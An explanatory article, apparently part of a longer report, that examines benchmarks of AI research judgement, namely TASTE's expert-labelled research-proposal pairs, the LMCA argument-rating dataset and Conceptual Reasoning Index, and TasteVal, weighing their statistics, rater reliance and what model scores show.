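Baig and colleagues highlight a rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, but the 68% covers only strongly confident judgements after discussion. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, which went from 53% to 49%. It seems to have helped only the confident judgements, though the evidence for this is weak. The 68% comes from 58 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least 12 percentage points. One researcher supplied 30 of those comparisons, and that researcher's agreement was only 2 points higher than across all their first scores.

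Baig and colleagues also tried averaging each confident researcher's first score with their partner's, without using the discussion. Agreement was 57%, so the discussion may have added something that averaging doesn't. The table is equally consistent with a more modest explanation, that strong confidence after a discussion mainly identifies the proposals on which researchers would have agreed anyway.

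Requiring a wider gap between the two scores raised agreement more. When the confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points, agreement rose from 68% to 83%, though only 18 comparisons met this requirement. To get more comparisons, the team compared proposals written for different questions, which is possible because every researcher used the same scale. In these comparisons, the same requirement raised agreement from 64% to 79%, on 135 comparisons.

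The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before an hour of discussion. On the forum LessWrong, where Baig and colleagues also posted their results, a reader objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion. The objection has some merit. Six minutes is enough for researchers to notice that a proposal repeats a paper they know, but hardly enough to think through whether the proposal's main experiment would work.

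### From ratings to 92 pairs

Every pair in the final test had to meet three conditions:

- One researcher had rated both proposals with strong confidence after discussion.
- That researcher's scores differed by at least two points.
- Neither proposal appeared in more than ten pairs.

The last condition cut the set from 166 pairs to 92, because one popular proposal had appeared in 40 of the original pairs. The remaining 92 pairs cover 50 proposals. In 74 of these pairs, the two proposals answer different questions.

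The expert baseline of 77% is partly simulated. For most pairs, no single researcher outside the original discussion had rated both proposals, so Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from a different outside researcher and checked whether the higher score went to the proposal the label favored. Suppose each proposal had outside scores of 3 and 2. Of the four possible combinations, two are ties, which the team dropped, one agrees with the label and one disagrees. The disagreement could arise simply because one researcher is stricter than another, so Baig and colleagues think 77% is slightly too low.

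Other features of the method could make the baseline too high. The team judged its filters partly by how much they raised agreement, then calculated the baseline from the same ratings, so a new group of researchers might agree with the labels less often. The baseline also depends on which pairs the cap removed. When the team removed pairs at random instead, the baseline ranged from 70% to 82%.

Two of the ten recruited researchers supplied 65 of the 92 preference labels, one giving 38 and the other 27. Others checked their choices, but a model will do well if its judgments match those two researchers' preferences, and may not if they match those of the other eight.

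### How close models came

Baig and colleagues gave 19 models the researchers' rubric and showed them each pair in both orders, with and without the original questions. These are some of the scores:

| | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|
| Researchers (estimate) | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% |
| Grok 4.5 | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% |
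| Average of all 19 models | 52% |

A score of 60% means about 55 of the 92 pairs. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 4% of the time, but if 19 people did so, there would be about an even chance that at least one of them reached 55. Fable 5's top score is therefore weak evidence of skill by itself. It is more persuasive that its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both settings.

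The results don't show that models lack this kind of judgement, either. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, and more in practice because the pairs share proposals. When the team removed the four most frequent proposals, leaving 52 pairs, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%, a gap that could easily be chance.

Newer models did not reliably do better. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 51%, while Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scored 56%. But much of Haiku's score came from the four most frequent proposals. On the 52 pairs without them, Haiku scored 40% and Opus 5 scored 56%.

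### Where the models went wrong

Swapping the order of the two proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by an average of up to 25 percentage points. Models that shifted more also tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.46), even though the final scores average both orders, which cancels a simple preference for one position. Perhaps order has more influence when a model has little basis for choosing between the proposals. Sensitivity to order can't be what limited Fable 5's accuracy, because swapping the proposals shifted its answers by only 4 points, no more than rerunning the same prompt did.

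Models also gave too much weight to the question. The rubric requires researchers to assume that every proposal answers its question well enough and to judge the idea itself. Models received the same rubric, but when both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on how well each one answered it, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on same-question pairs by an average of 17 points.

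Only 18 pairs are of this kind, but 16 of the 19 models got fewer than half of them right when the question was visible, so the pattern is too widespread to dismiss. Fable 5 got 31% of them right, compared with 69% of the other 74 pairs, where the researchers' estimated accuracy was 76%. Much of Fable 5's shortfall therefore comes from a single tendency that is easy to correct. The vaccination agency could check for it by having its judge compare proposals with and without the agency's brief in the prompt.

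Baig and colleagues used five models to judge which proposal in each pair was more important, more feasible and more novel. The models' judgments of importance correlated with their own choices of the better proposal at 0.56 to 0.83, but with the researchers' choices at only 0.07 to 0.23. Their judgments of novelty correlated with the researchers' choices at 0.36 to 0.51, but hardly at all with the models' own choices.

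Models may therefore detect a quality that researchers value but give it little weight in their verdicts. If so, having a judge rate novelty separately and letting experts set its weight could work better than one overall verdict. Nobody has tested this on new proposals, and the pattern comes from so few pairs that it might not appear in a larger sample.

### What the rubric and examples added

The team also compared four versions of the prompt. The examples were researchers' scores and comments on proposals for other questions.

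| Model | Neither | Rubric only | Examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |
| Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |

The rubric helped all five models at least a little. Examples helped GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 but made Opus 5 worse. The models' explanations suggest that they used the examples to learn individual researchers' habits. In one explanation, a model noted that a particular researcher tends to give 3s and marks down projects that rely on synthetic data. Such habits are sensible to use when predicting that researcher's scores but are a poor basis for deciding whether a project is worth doing, so Baig and colleagues report the rubric-only results as the main ones.

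With both the rubric and examples, Kimi K3 scored 66%, well above the highest headline score of 60%. The main prompt asks the model to predict a researcher's choice. When the team asked for the model's own opinion instead, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% and Sonnet 5 fell from 52% to 46%. One prompt is therefore a weak basis for ranking models whose scores are a few points apart, though choosing the best prompt for each model after seeing these results would exaggerate how good the models are.

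### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Philosophical answers are even harder to check, since no experiment would settle most philosophical questions. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, avoid this problem by rating arguments. People who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true can often agree on whether a particular objection to it is good, especially when they can see the argument it responds to. One common objection is that utilitarianism breaks down when the amount of good is infinite. This is a strong objection to a general defence of the theory, but nearly irrelevant to a defence that covers only finite cases.

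The dataset, called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), consists of short texts that defend a position and arguments against them. The topics include ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. A 2025 version had 442 positions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 LMCA had 560 positions, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 expert ratings.

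In the 2025 version, most of the positions came from books, magazines, blogs and forums, while models had written about half of the arguments. To find difficult arguments, the team had models generate many and selected from those on which the best model judges disagreed. This is a cheap way to find cases worth paying an expert to label, and the vaccination agency could use it too. It misses cases where all the judges make the same mistake, but the team also added some arguments that the judges had mistakenly rated highly.

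Raters give each argument seven scores between 0 and 1:

| Score | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How important the disputed point is to the position |
| Strength | How successfully the argument attacks that point |
| Correctness | How far the argument's claims are true |
| Clarity | How unambiguous it is after careful reading |
| Dead weight | How much of it isn't criticism of the position |
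| Single issue | How far it keeps to one point |
| Overall | The rater's general verdict |

One position in the dataset supposedly derives a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One critic replies that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this reply overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 because the premise only reports what somebody believes. A better reply, which the raters scored 0.95, 1 and 1, locates the moral claim in the second premise, because if all her beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave the first reply 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness. The model had recognised a familiar kind of objection without checking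 whether it applied.

### Comparing a judge's ratings with the experts'

The 2025 version of the dataset came with two measures of error. One compares rankings. For every pair of arguments against the same position, a judge loses nothing if it puts them in the same order as the expert. Otherwise, it loses the difference between the expert's two scores. In symbols, with h for the expert's overall scores,

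ranking loss = (sum of |hᵢ − hⱼ| over the pairs in the wrong order) / (number of pairs)

Suppose the expert rates three arguments 1.00, 0.35 and 0.05. A judge that swaps the top two has a loss of 0.65/3, or 0.22, while one that swaps the bottom two has a loss of 0.30/3, or 0.10. The final loss is the average over all positions. Of the 442 positions, 163 had only one rated argument and so can't contribute.

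The other measure is a weighted average of the errors on the separate scores, with two adjustments. If the expert found an argument very unclear, only the clarity and overall scores count, since the expert may not have understood it well enough to rate the rest. Strength and centrality count as a single number, their product, because raters divide credit between the two differently. For example, Emery Cooper gave one argument about voting systems 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while another rater gave it 0.34 and 0.94, but the products are nearly equal, at 0.34 and 0.32.

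The public leaderboard now uses a simpler measure. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the LMCA score is the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts'. Correlation doesn't measure leniency, so a judge whose ratings were all 0.2 too high could still get a perfect score.

Some of a judge's success may also come from recognising style. Cooper and colleagues warned in 2025 that arguments by models were disproportionately weak, while long arguments they had written themselves were almost always strong. A judge could therefore do fairly well by guessing whether a model or a person wrote each argument. Testing the judge separately on arguments by models and arguments by people would show how much of its success comes from such guesses.

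### Reliance on one rater

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, and more than half have only one rating. LMCA therefore largely tests whether a model agrees with one experienced researcher. Having one main rater makes the labels consistent, so a judge doesn't need to adjust for how strict each rater is. But a model might lose points for disagreeing with Cooper where other philosophers would agree with the model.

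Several checks reduce this risk. Four to six people independently rated about 50 of the arguments, then discussed them for seven to eight hours in total. Cooper and colleagues report that experts agree with one another much more than models agree with experts. But the raters are colleagues who apply a rubric they know well, so they may agree more than philosophers from different schools would.

Cooper also reviewed her largest disagreements with the strongest model judges, and the dataset keeps the original rating whenever a rater changes a score. This review is a good way to catch slips, since a short argument takes only 5 to 15 minutes to rate. However, it misses errors that Cooper and the models share, so the revisions can raise models' scores slightly without making every label more accurate.

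### Scoring an argument that no expert has read

LMCA can also test how well models argue. Suppose a position already has three expert-rated arguments. One model writes a fourth, and a second model, the judge, rates it after reading the rubric, the position and the three rated arguments.

The examples are more likely to help in LMCA than in TASTE, because they show how an expert rated objections to the same position, while those in TASTE concerned other questions. If the expert gave a low centrality score to an objection about a side remark, the judge can infer that another objection to that remark also deserves a low score. The examples offer less guidance when a new argument raises a point that none of the three addressed, and such arguments are the most likely to be valuable.

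*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* calls the resulting ratings fairly accurate but gives no figure. One could measure the accuracy by hiding one expert rating at a time and having the judge predict it from the others. That wouldn't show whether the judge is as accurate on arguments from a newer model. The index doesn't include this test of arguing yet, but the team hopes to add it.

Training a model may make it a better judge than giving it examples in a prompt. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports evidence that simple fine-tuning can bring out models' ability to evaluate conceptual reasoning, and suggests building reward models this way.

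### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines LMCA with two other tests:

| Test | What it measures | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Agreement with expert ratings of arguments | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | Whether a model's beliefs and preferences are consistent | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Correct answers to 407 questions in decision theory | 20% | About 100 |

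The overall ceiling is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100, or 91. The LMCA ceiling is 85 because expert ratings are noisy, so even the best possible judge would not match them exactly. In a standard model of rating noise, the best judge's correlation with one rater is the square root of the correlation between two equally noisy raters. In that model, a ceiling of 0.85 implies that experts' ratings correlate with each other at about 0.72.

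ACCoRD uses 567 logical constraints that the team checked by hand. For example, the probability a model gives to "A and B" shouldn't exceed the one it gives to A alone. Inconsistency is a good reason to distrust a model's reasoning, but consistency isn't evidence that its answers are true, since a model that gave both statements 50% would satisfy this constraint whatever A and B were.

As of August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 (margin of error 2.1 points). Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024. DTBench had little room left to measure improvement, since Fable 5 answered 98% of its questions correctly. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that leading models would start to reach the LMCA ceiling in about a year.

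An index of 73.6 means that Opus 5 scored at least 56 on LMCA, even if it got full marks on the other two tests. The same model scored 51% on TASTE, where guessing gives 50%. The labels probably explain part of the difference, because LMCA's main rater applied a detailed rubric, while TASTE's researchers often disagreed. LMCA also includes both plainly wrong and decisive arguments, whereas a single model wrote all of TASTE's proposals, and several rounds of selection had already removed many of the weaker ones. A careful reader can often find the flaw in an argument on the page, as with Aunt Dahlia, but a research proposal's main weakness may be that its experiment won't work, which a reader can't tell from the text.

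### Research judgement measured by experiments

A third test, *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), uses results instead of opinions to measure how well a model chooses experiments. It gives the model a fixed research problem from AI development. The model designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. This continues until the model has used 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours have passed. Every model works with the same coding agent, so differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison.

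The main measure is how much compute a model needs to match an expert's score. If the expert needs 40 chip-hours and the model reaches the same score in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Sherburn recruited 24 experts for the eight tasks, with at least two for each, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline. This baseline is demanding because the best of several attempts is usually better than a typical expert's.

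Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3, and each run cost about a thirtieth of the experts' average. The model used computing more efficiently than the expert baseline, but with only eight tasks, the size of its advantage is uncertain (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

How fast models are improving depends on the measure. Leading models' multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have doubled at a steady rate, every 14.6 months. Both trends can be real if each addition of computing raises scores by less than the one before. Suppose an expert scores 60 after 20 hours and 62 after 40. A model that scores 62 after 20 hours is twice as efficient as the expert but scores only two points more in the same time.

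One model beats experts at research in TasteVal, while slightly older models can barely predict experts' preferences in TASTE. These results are compatible because only TasteVal gives the model feedback. If its first experiment fails, the model loses some computing time, learns something and chooses again. A judge in TASTE reads two plans once and never finds out what would have happened. The vaccination agency's judge is in the same position, unless the agency can run small pilot clinics and report the results before the judge chooses again.

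The two tests also cover different parts of research. Sherburn counts choosing a good problem as part of research taste but leaves it out of the test by fixing the problem in advance. In TASTE, choosing the problem is a large part of the task, and the researchers disagreed with each other about it. A model could be excellent at finding the next useful experiment but poor at judging which question deserves four months of work.

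Finally, the standards differ. A model fails a TASTE pair whenever it disagrees with the researcher, even if its preferred project would have turned out better. Nobody has carried out the 135 proposals, and when other researchers carried out a set of ideas about language models, the ratings those ideas had received beforehand hardly predicted the results. So a low score on TASTE shows that a model doesn't share these researchers' preferences, which matters to anyone who wants it to stand in for them, but it isn't direct evidence that the model would choose worse projects.

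To find out, someone could carry out both proposals in a sample of the pairs. The fellowship allows two people, four months and $15,000 of computing a month for each project, so ten pairs would take 160 person-months and up to $1.2 million of computing. Coding agents like the one in TasteVal could probably do much of the work for less. Experts would still have to judge how much each project mattered for safety, but they could use its results instead of only its proposal.
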